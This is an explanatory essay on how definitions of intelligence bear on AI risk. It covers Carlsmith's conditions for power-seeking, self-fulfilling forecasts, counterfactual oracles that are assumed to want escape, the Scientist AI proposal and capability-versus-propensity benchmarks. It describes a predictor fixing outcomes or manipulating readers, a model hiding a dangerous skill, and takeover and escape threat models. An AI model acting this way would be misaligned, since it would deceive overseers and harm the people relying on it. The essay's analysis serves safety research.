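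AI systems may also obtain some of the other inputs in ways that people can't. One commenter on Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model, all pursuing the same goals. Human groups depend on somebody who is good at directing others, and the commenter thinks power usually goes to that person. The copies might cooperate without needing anyone to direct them. They could also combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, which individual humans rarely do.

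The reply is strong if the copies share goals, but copies with different instructions might not. Pooling solves the problem of cooperation within the group, but the copies would still need computers, which people own and could switch off, and they would still have to deal with people to get a factory or a bank loan.

People can also simply give AI systems access. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. These figures are from 2025 or earlier. The group argues that much of this use bypassed institutions, because doctors didn't wait for a hospital committee to buy a system. That makes it less likely that careful organizations will control how much influence AI gets. However, a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the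 decision, though the chatbot may influence it. The chatbot's power depends on how often doctors follow its suggestions and whether anyone would notice a bad one.

### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power

A system that could gain power might not try to. In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what must be true before an AI system seeks power in ways its developers didn't intend, which he calls going rogue. He groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

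- Agency: the system can make plans and choose between them. In the case at hand, its behavior actually results from such planning, and it is coherent enough to carry the plan out. The plans it considers include going rogue, so its world model must be good enough to show it how power could be gained and used.
- Motivation: the system cares at least a little about what happens in the world as a result of its actions. It also cares about a period long enough to gain the power and use it.
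- Incentives: taking everything into account, going rogue looks better to the system than its best alternative.

Carlsmith distinguishes capability from behavior within the agency conditions, although capability has no separate heading in this list. A language model may be able to plan without using planning to produce a given output. A test of planning ability would therefore establish the first agency condition, that the model can plan, but not the second, that planning drives its behavior.

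For the incentive conditions, Carlsmith compares the system to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. If she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false name. She considers how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how satisfied she is with her job. One can write her choice as an inequality. She steals if

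p × (payout − inhibition) + (1 − p) × failure > job

where p is her probability of success. Carlsmith assumes a 50% chance of success but doesn't put numbers on the rest. Suppose the payout is worth 100 points to her, her inhibition costs 60, failure is worth −50 and the job is worth 10. The left side is then −5, so she stays honest. If she became so good at hacking that p rose to 99%, the left side would be about 39 and she would steal, although her motives were the same as before. But if she disliked stealing enough for the inhibition to cost 95, even a 99% chance of success would give her only about 4.5 points, and she would keep her job.

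Greater capability affects this calculation mostly by improving a system's options, since it raises the chance of success and may open up better routes. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments rely on an extreme case, a system that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do, so it needs only some preference for having taken over. If "superintelligent" already means "able to take over easily", a superintelligent system can do so by definition. Otherwise, the extreme case assumes that a system would be far ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith finds such a lead worryingly plausible but thinks people may well be able to avoid it.

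He expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default, because companies want systems that can run a project or a business on their own. He is much less sure that the incentive conditions will hold. Developers can shape a system's motives or its options, and he expects safety to come from doing both, much as societies prevent crime by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods mostly restrict the options.

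F, the forecaster, and S, which always turns the dial to 8, don't make plans, so neither could go rogue as described. S would still be dangerous if setting 8 did harm. Carlsmith's conditions cover one kind of danger, and some other kinds don't require a power-seeking agent.

### What each definition brings into view

A person may ask a model to write a persuasive email and then use it to steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the model often can't distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, because the harm depends on how the attacker combines the email with other steps.

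A forecast can also cause harm if people act on it. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail this week, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. This can happen even if the system's only goal is accuracy, and the failure will make its forecast look accurate.

People may also lose control gradually, by delegating more and more work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes this danger. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. This could happen through ordinary competition among Patel's automated firms, without any single system seeking power or disobeying anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow harms to society, such as growing inequality and concentration of power. They call these harms extremely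 serious but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

The table compares what someone would be likely to notice if they looked for danger only where a definition finds intelligence.

| Danger | Goal achievement | Environment modification | Prediction or compression | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by an agent | In view | In view, if one counts power the system could gain | Hidden, apart from the knowledge it would need | Early warning of new skills, but not of motives |
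| Harmful advice that people use | Hidden, if one looks only for harmful goals in the system | In view, if effects through people count | The knowledge is in view, its use is hidden | Hidden, if the model has stopped learning |
| Influence through forecasts | Hidden, if the system's goal is accuracy | In view, if effects through readers count | Hidden, because a forecast that makes itself true scores well | Hidden |
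| Gradual loss of control | Hidden, because each system may do what its owner wants | In view for all systems together, easy to miss for each one | Hidden | Partly in view, as a guide to how fast AI can take over new work |

These are judgments about where attention tends to go, and a careful analyst could find any of the dangers under any definition. The environment modification column looks best because every danger in the table is a change to the world, but three of its four entries depend on whether one counts possible or indirect effects. Someone who takes "modifying the environment" to mean robots and hacked computers will miss the dangers from advice and forecasts.

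Defining intelligence by its effects can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system's danger, because they treat intelligence and effects as the same thing. Someone who sees a model prove difficult theorems may call it highly intelligent and conclude that it must be powerful, although nobody has given it access to anything. Someone else may see a system that only writes forecasts, conclude that it isn't very intelligent because it changes nothing directly, and decide that nobody needs to watch it.

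Defining intelligence as prediction prevents people from inferring that a system has power because it can prove theorems, but it can also make a system seem like a harmless observer long after its owner has connected it to bank accounts and email.

### "Influence" in legal definitions

Lawmakers have had to decide how much a definition of AI should refer to its effects. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the European Union adopted very similar wording in its AI Act of 2024. Both define an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

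Influence in this sense is much broader than physical action. A credit score can influence whether a bank grants a loan, and a recommendation can influence what somebody reads, although a person or another program may take the final step. The word "virtual" extends the definitions to effects on software and data. The definitions therefore cover systems that produce harmful advice or influential forecasts, even if those systems have no goals of their own in Carlsmith's sense. Both definitions mention objectives, but these may be implicit, and a task such as predicting the machine's setting seems to be enough.

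The definitions determine which systems the rules cover, and they don't rank systems by intelligence or danger. If F learned to read the gauge from data, it would probably count as an AI system, because it infers a prediction that somebody could act on. S would probably not count, because it ignores its input and infers nothing, even though only S moves the dial.

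## Whether a system can be competent without changing its surroundings

System F forecasts the machine's setting and never touches the dial. How competent such a system could become depends on whether a competence can exist without being used, whether a system can gain one without acting, and whether it can use one without influencing what it is competent about. Someone could accept that an AI system might understand banking without ever moving money, but deny that it could publish forecasts about banks without affecting them.

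### Competence that nobody uses

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent Portuguese speaker who spends a year among people who don't know the language never speaks it, but loses little competence.

Philosophers have long tried to analyze abilities as conditionals. Roughly, a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. It isn't clear that AI models ever try to do anything, so one version of the analysis replaces trying with a weaker condition. On this version, a model can do a task if, under some suitable conditions (such as a good prompt), it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task.

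One can test that explanation by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 42 when a user asks for the sum of 19 and 23. If it is adding, the answer should become 43 when 20 replaces 19 and stay the same when the user rewords the question. If the user had told the model to answer 42 to everything, it would have been right by coincidence, so the answer would be no evidence that it can add.

The same test distinguishes F from S, the system that always turns the dial to 8. If S also announced "8" every morning, it would be right every day. But it would keep announcing "8" after somebody disconnected the dial, so its perfect record isn't evidence that it can forecast. F's forecast changes with the gauge reading and stays the same if somebody repaints the machine.

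This analysis also handles a model that does badly on purpose. Its wrong answers aren't attempts at the task, so they don't count against its ability. That suits threat models, since a model that hides a dangerous skill still has it. But an evaluator has to decide which failures to ignore. If she dismisses 95 failures in 100 trials because the model wasn't attempting the task, the five remaining successes are weak evidence of ability.

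The phrase "suitable conditions" is also ambiguous. F can't turn the dial by itself, but it could with a short control program. If the program counts as one of the conditions, F is able to control the machine, but if the program and F make up a new system, only that system has the ability. Nothing about F determines which description is right. Someone assessing risk should probably include any program that a user could easily add.

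So unused competence is a coherent idea. The conditional also leaves out whether a system would ever use its competence, which depends on its propensities.

### Learning without acting

As long as nobody touches the machine, F forecasts equally well whether the gauge's needle drives the machine or only measures something inside it. But if someone pushed the needle to 3, the machine would be at setting 3 with a probability of 90% if the needle drives it and only 12.5% if it doesn't. F can't learn which is true by watching the untouched machine, however long it watches.

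Observation alone identifies causes in a few cases, but usually somebody has to intervene, though not necessarily the learner. If the records include days when an engineer pushed the needle, F can learn what happened next without pushing anything. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the data in a scientific paper still come from interventions, even for someone who only reads the paper. Language models learn from text that is full of experiments, repairs and debugging sessions, often with explanations of why they worked.

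They asked whether a system could learn to be a scientist from a textbook and then run new experiments successfully. In their simplest test, five variables, A to E, affect one another in a pattern that changes every round. The system can first set each variable once and see what happens. It then has to make a particular variable as large as possible. The system learned only by imitating recordings of an expert that did both parts optimally.

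D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any recording, but it strongly influenced E in the tests, and the system had to discover and use that influence. The system earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's much better than those of any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. When Lampinen and colleagues used ten variables and marked five as relevant, the system learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

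They also tried a game in which a player must find out whether color, shape or texture determines the reward. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, saw four worked examples in which only two of these features mattered. It could then handle a case where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results have limits. The causal networks were small, and active learning is often more efficient. Most importantly, the system had to intervene during the test, because observation alone wasn't enough to show how a new set of variables worked. A system therefore doesn't have to act to learn how to experiment, but it or someone else must act before it can learn the causes in an unfamiliar case.

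*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* seems at first to disagree. Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that none of these requires a body, but that all except prediction require grounding, which ties symbols to something outside them that behaves consistently. They say understanding causes also requires interaction, because an agent has to learn what each of its actions changes.

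Ma and Narayanan also claim that a program without interaction could not generalize beyond its training. The experiments with the five variables suggest that this is too strong. The system never interacted with anything during training, yet the strategy it learned worked on patterns of causes that the recordings had excluded. Their claim is more plausible if they mean that discovering a new cause takes interaction.

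A system without a body can still change a great deal around it. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server whose goal is to earn a certain amount of money. It writes and sells software, looks for better-paid work, and asks a cooperative human to transfer funds and get it past websites that block bots. Their definition includes motivation, so they are also describing a system that wants something, as Chen did by requiring a motive to benefit from predictions.

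### When an answer changes the outcome

Suppose the owner lets F control the dial but still judges it on log loss. As an observer, F loses about 0.75 bits a day. If it turned the dial to 8 every morning and gave setting 8 a probability of 100%, it would lose 0 bits. It would no longer need what it had learned about the gauge, because the best strategy is now to do what S does and predict the result. Any other setting would work just as well, so log loss doesn't penalize F for choosing a harmful one.

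LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* has a similar example. A footballer who plays for Brazil wants to predict a World Cup result correctly, so he predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. LawZero, a nonprofit, is trying to build a predictor without this incentive.

Having the dial doesn't mean that F will use it this way. If F learned from an archive of past days, none of its forecasts could have changed the recorded settings, so training never rewarded control. The danger arises if the owner keeps training F on days when it has the dial, or tries out many versions and keeps whichever scores best. Versions that fix the setting would then win. (Active inference, which treats changing one's forecast and changing the world as two ways to reduce the same error, makes a similar overlap part of its theory.)

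Taking the dial away doesn't remove the problem if people read the forecasts, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Such a forecast is called performative. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be exactly right, but the expected log loss is 0.29 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. A forecaster that chose its answers to keep its loss low would publish the 99% forecast and set off the run, because that makes the outcome easier to predict.

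In other cases no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose forecast chance of failure is 50% or higher, which cuts the actual chance to 1%, while a bank with a lower forecast gets no help and fails 80% of the time. Any number the forecaster publishes will be wrong. Its readers may want it to be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope for predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A forecaster that has to be right about what happens after its warning has little incentive to warn anyone.

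### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One proposed remedy is to reward a forecaster only for forecasts that nobody sees. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply it to an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

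Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. No human ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and pays the oracle a reward.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's expected reward is

probability of an erasure × expected accuracy score if an erasure occurs

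The oracle can't influence the probability, so it does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. It gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward if anyone reads the answer. If the bank would have a 5% chance of failing with no published forecast, the oracle answers 5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors saw a company's prediction, its profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6.

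The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones didn't. Under the formula, even a perfect counterfactual prediction is too low when published, by 30% of what the company would have earned if no one had seen the prediction. A published prediction of 10.5 for the company above would have come true, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

That error is the most obvious drawback of the method. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people do read it. This is ideal for a warning about a disaster, but much less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn now that everyone has seen the forecast.

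The method also makes learning slow, since the oracle gets feedback only when its answer is erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, it learns from one question in 100. Researchers then have to find out what happened in those cases. If the question was whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment even though they can't see the oracle's advice. They can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world where people read the second one's answer.

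*Counterfactual Planning* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world the oracle plans with. This avoids hiding real answers, but makes the oracle's answers depend on how well that imagined world matches what would have happened.

None of this would help if F still controlled the dial, because it could set the dial on the hidden days too. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle can affect the world only through its answers and can't tamper with the automatic scoring. If a system can act in other ways, it can still affect the world when its answers are hidden.

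They also propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers people believe to be safe. It must optimize only for the reward for its current answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones. A message could also be split between two oracles. If nobody is sure that messages longer than 5 bits are safe, asking two oracles for 5 bits each doesn't make the combined 10 bits safe, unless people can check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. This design limits the oracle's influence on people, but the oracle could still pick a self-fulfilling answer.

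### What a competent agent must know

The results so far concern what a predictor can do without acting. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead ask what agents that act well must be able to predict.

The agent operates in a world with a finite number of states. It can observe which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Someone gives it a goal, which may be many subgoals in sequence, such as "reach the workshop, then the store, then the workshop again", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is close enough to the best possible.

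Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can work out how its world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, the estimate is off by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

- n is the largest number of subgoals in a goal that the agent can handle.
- δ is its failure rate. With δ = 0.1, its chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible chance.

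The method estimates a probability from an agent's choices, without the agent having to state it. Suppose a worn dial produces setting 8 with some unknown probability when the agent turns it there. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a left button and then getting setting 8 at most 50 times in 100 attempts, or by pressing a right button and then getting it more than 50 times. If the dial usually works, a competent agent presses the right button. We then raise the threshold from 50 to 60, 70 and so on. If the agent switches to the left button at about 90, the dial probably works about 90% of the time.

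For P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.045. With up to 1,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.014. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues still recovered a good model from them, and it improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

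The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about how its world works. A world model becomes necessary when an agent has to plan over several steps.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original theorem's assumptions. The agent no longer has to see the whole state of its world, and it may choose some actions at random. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but an agent can't use it to avoid learning how the world works. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original assumed.

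S shows why the theorem has to assume competence at many goals. It controls the machine perfectly but has no information about it. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 is supposed to show that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that under this theorem any fixed rule qualifies as a model, even one that always gives the same action. By that standard, S would contain a model of the machine. Under their own theorem, S need not contain one, because it would fail if someone asked for setting 3.

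So for this kind of agent, achieving many multi-step goals requires accurate prediction. The theorem shows only that the information is present in how the agent chooses actions. As its authors acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan.

### From a predictor to an agent

The converse is false, because F could know exactly what every position of the dial would do and still never turn it. A world model describes what an action would cause, but it doesn't include a goal or any means of acting.

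F as first described may not have a world model in this sense, because it predicts what the machine will do when left alone. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term loosely for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict future observations and actions together, and even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model. For risk, it matters whether a system can predict what would happen if somebody acted.

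If a system can be competent without changing its surroundings, it needs little more to control them. For example, to choose tomorrow's setting for a dial with eight positions, a control program needs only a forecast for each position and a way to compare the forecasts.

Planning further ahead takes more computation but doesn't require more knowledge. There are more than a billion ways to set the dial over ten days. But if each day's state depends only on the previous state and the dial, the program can work backward from the last day and compare eight actions in each of eight states on each of ten days, for a total of 640 cases. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to find good actions for any well-defined goal, without further experience of the environment.

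Real tasks are more complicated. A program meant to run a company would first have to generate plans worth comparing, and it might query the predictor about actions very unlike anything in the predictor's training data. Even so, anyone with a good predictor and a control such as a dial already has most of what an agent needs.

### Tools and the Scientist AI

Since a system can predict without acting, some people propose building only systems that predict. A "tool AI" would analyze a problem and show people its answer, leaving them to decide what to do. It would have no goal of its own beyond answering.

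An obvious objection is that people would not leave the system as a pure tool. A company that has to approve every suggestion will often be slower than one that lets its software act without approval. Agents can also gather the evidence they need, whereas a tool has to wait for somebody to run the right experiment. Both points could hold even if a pure tool were perfectly safe. Another objection is that the system might not be a pure tool in the first place. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a 2012 warning from Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its aims conflict with those of its users.

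The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators try to meet the second objection through training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They wanted it to help human researchers, block dangerous actions by other AI systems, and assist in building more advanced AI safely. A later overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. The plan is to limit the first two while increasing intelligence as far as possible. This makes sense only if intelligence doesn't already include the other two, as it would if it were defined by environment modification.

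*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version so far. The system's central component takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Two features of the component's training are supposed to keep it from acquiring goals.

The training data separate facts from claims. If a website says a drug is safe, the predictor learns only that the website said so, and has to infer from all its evidence whether the drug is safe. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, which may teach it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, while the predictor treats such writing as something to explain.

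Training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers are not allowed to choose between two versions based on which forecast better after release, because this could favor a version that made its own forecasts come true, just as it would teach F to fix the dial.

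A separate program supplies any agency that the wider system needs. It takes a goal from the user, makes a plan and proposes actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the risk before any action is taken, and it checks answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to serious harm, so the system refuses to answer.

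### How strong the safety case is

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause a given kind of harm too often even with the safety check in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, one groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training has favored some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

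The argument that R is small concerns harms that require many errors, where a predictor would have to wrongly approve every step of a harmful plan. If it approved each step independently with a one-half chance, it would approve all 40 steps of a plan about once in a trillion attempts. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards causing harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common only by accident.

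Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem is reassuring only if C and R are small. Errors often have a common cause. A single error about a class of chemicals could lead a predictor to approve all 40 steps, and the chance of this might be far higher than one in a trillion. Bengio and colleagues allow for such patterns in C and R, so they don't invalidate the proof, but showing that a real system is safe would require estimating both quantities. They also describe what separating facts from claims must achieve, but don't give a finished method for doing it.

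LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, states that the argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. The paper adds that the proof covers one predictor at a time and doesn't establish that the available data are good enough to reveal every serious hazard.

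LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of accuracy on the fixed training data, but once the dial is connected, an honest F loses 0.75 bits a day and a manipulative F loses none. A predictor that doesn't steer has a worse record whenever steering would have made the world easier to predict. Its owner might then be tempted to replace it with one with a better record.

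Performative forecasts raise a further difficulty because announcing them can change the outcome. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. In the bank example, it would report that announcing a 5% chance of failure leads to a 5% chance, and announcing 99% leads to a 99% chance. The surrounding program then chooses between these two accurate forecasts by rules that people can inspect, and a sensible rule would pick the 5% forecast. If no forecast would be accurate, the program can choose one that comes close. Using such rules seems better than leaving the choice to a score, but it is still a choice about whether the bank survives. The design moves that influence from the predictor to rules that someone has to write.

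Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, summarized two other doubts critics have about the approach. It might prove less technically sound in practice, and it might arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success. F's case illustrates one possible consequence, since a predictor good enough to foresee the effects of any action would be valuable to everyone who wanted to build an agent.

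Bengio also plans to go beyond prediction. Wiblin reports Bengio's view that developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and LawZero is already working on agentic extensions. The plan partly answers the objection that tools lose to agents, but it goes beyond what the published proof covers.

How much the worry about timing matters depends on how a Scientist AI is used. To replace commercial agents, it would need to do their work about as well as they do. It could be less capable if it only checked their actions, because recognizing a dangerous plan is often easier than devising one. But it would still have to foresee the consequences of a more capable agent's plans, and if it fell too far behind, it would miss the danger in the most sophisticated plans first.

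## Measuring competence separately from intervention

LawZero wants to build a predictor with extensive knowledge that doesn't steer its environment. To check whether it had succeeded, LawZero would need one score for the system's knowledge or capability and another for how much the system changes its environment. The two scores would also have to vary independently, so that a system could score high on both, one or neither.

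Log loss doesn't meet this condition once a forecaster can turn the dial, because fixing the machine at setting 8 lowers the loss more than reading the gauge does. Optimization power fails in the opposite way, because F's score stays at the default no matter how well F comes to understand the gauge.

### What current tests reward

Forecasting tests come closest to measuring knowledge alone, because a system that forecasts next month's inflation, for example, has little chance of changing it. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a regularly and automatically updated set of 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have memorized the answers. Some questions come from databases, such as economic statistics, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Scores run from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess earns 50%, according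 to the research group Epoch AI.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, estimates that several AI systems match superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest, run that summer by the forecasting site Metaculus. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points.

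It is less clear how much of this knowledge is their own. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that by August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were shown, and none had demonstrably beaten it. The superforecasters' median came close but didn't beat it. A program that just copied the price would therefore have done very well on these questions. A score for knowledge needs to be compared with what anyone could score using the information in the question.

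As the gauge needle example showed, ordinary forecasts also can't reveal whether a system knows what an intervention would do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to test this knowledge with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and play on, as many times as they like. They can then compare the results with what an AI system predicted for that change. The researchers make all the changes, so the system only has to answer questions.

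In other tests, the system has to intervene to learn, but gets no credit for doing so. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let people and AI models explore 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and sandcastles. Players could press keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world as often as they wanted, and nothing they did earned points. They then faced one of three kinds of task:

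- Prediction: watch a partly covered recording and choose which of six pictures shows the hidden part of the last frame.
- Change detection: notice when one of the world's rules changes.
- Planning: bring part of the grid into a given pattern.

Only the planning task rewards a player for changing the world. A player that did well at prediction but badly at planning, compared with other players, would have some knowledge that it could not use to change the world.

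People beat all five 2025 models in every world and on every kind of task. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions people used while exploring, but the two together made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 cases. After a reset, people tended to repeat a similar series of moves, which is a sensible way to check a guess. The models often kept to the rules they had worked out while exploring, even when the test contradicted those rules.

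The comparison favors people, though. Warrier and colleagues gave each model one attempt at a problem, but had 20 people try it and used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human result. An all-or-nothing problem that only five of the 20 solved would count as solved. Newer models have mastered the exploration games of ARC-AGI-3, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) scores finished work instead. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the professional's brief and files, and trained evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude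 Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

An agent can fail at a project because it lacks knowledge, plans badly or stops too early, and its score doesn't distinguish between these causes. A reasoning test can't replace the project score either. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles were a poor guide to which models people preferred to use.

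The index also measures only some of an agent's changes to its environment. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require physical labor, dealing with people, or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Those jobs change the most outside the project folder. The evaluators judge only the finished product, so an agent that deleted the client's other files along the way could still pass.

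### Knowing and doing

Evaluators often distinguish capability from propensity. They measure capability by using helpful prompts and tools to try to get a system's best performance, and propensity by observing what the system does when nobody is pushing it to do well or badly. Some experiments have measured both in the same models and found a considerable gap between them.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Google's Gemma 2 models to imagine a room full of buttons. Each button gives a reward that varies around its own average, and the model has 50 turns to collect as much reward as possible. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then press that one often.

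The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time. Even when their reasoning was correct, 64% of their choices were greedy, meaning that they pressed whichever button had paid best among the few they had tried. When there were ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65% of them on average, and hardly any new ones after the tenth turn. The models would have been rated much more highly on their explanations than on their earnings.

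The smallest model also nearly always pressed a button again if it appeared many times in the record of past turns, however small its reward. Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. The models explored more and acted on their knowledge more often. They are small models from 2024, so the size of the gap between what they knew and what they did may not carry over to current systems. But the training result matters for threat models, because a system that knows how to do something harmful but fails to act on that knowledge may need only a little more training to succeed.

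Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, express this kind of gap as a number. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (achievable − random)

- Actual is the model's average result.
- Random is the average result of choosing actions at random.
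- Achievable is the average result the model would get if it made full use of its own abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but a measurement is typically off by about 10%. A tower of two blocks chosen at random averages 15 centimeters. With five blocks to choose from, a builder who knew every height exactly would average 17.5 centimeters.

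Suppose a model measures well enough to build a 17-centimeter tower but stops measuring early and reaches only 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A less skilled model that could reach only 16, and did, would score 1 for a tower of the same height because it used its full ability.

To find out what was achievable, Everitt and colleagues gave each model only the measuring task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which blocks a builder with those errors would choose. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced its actions with random ones or inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.

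Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

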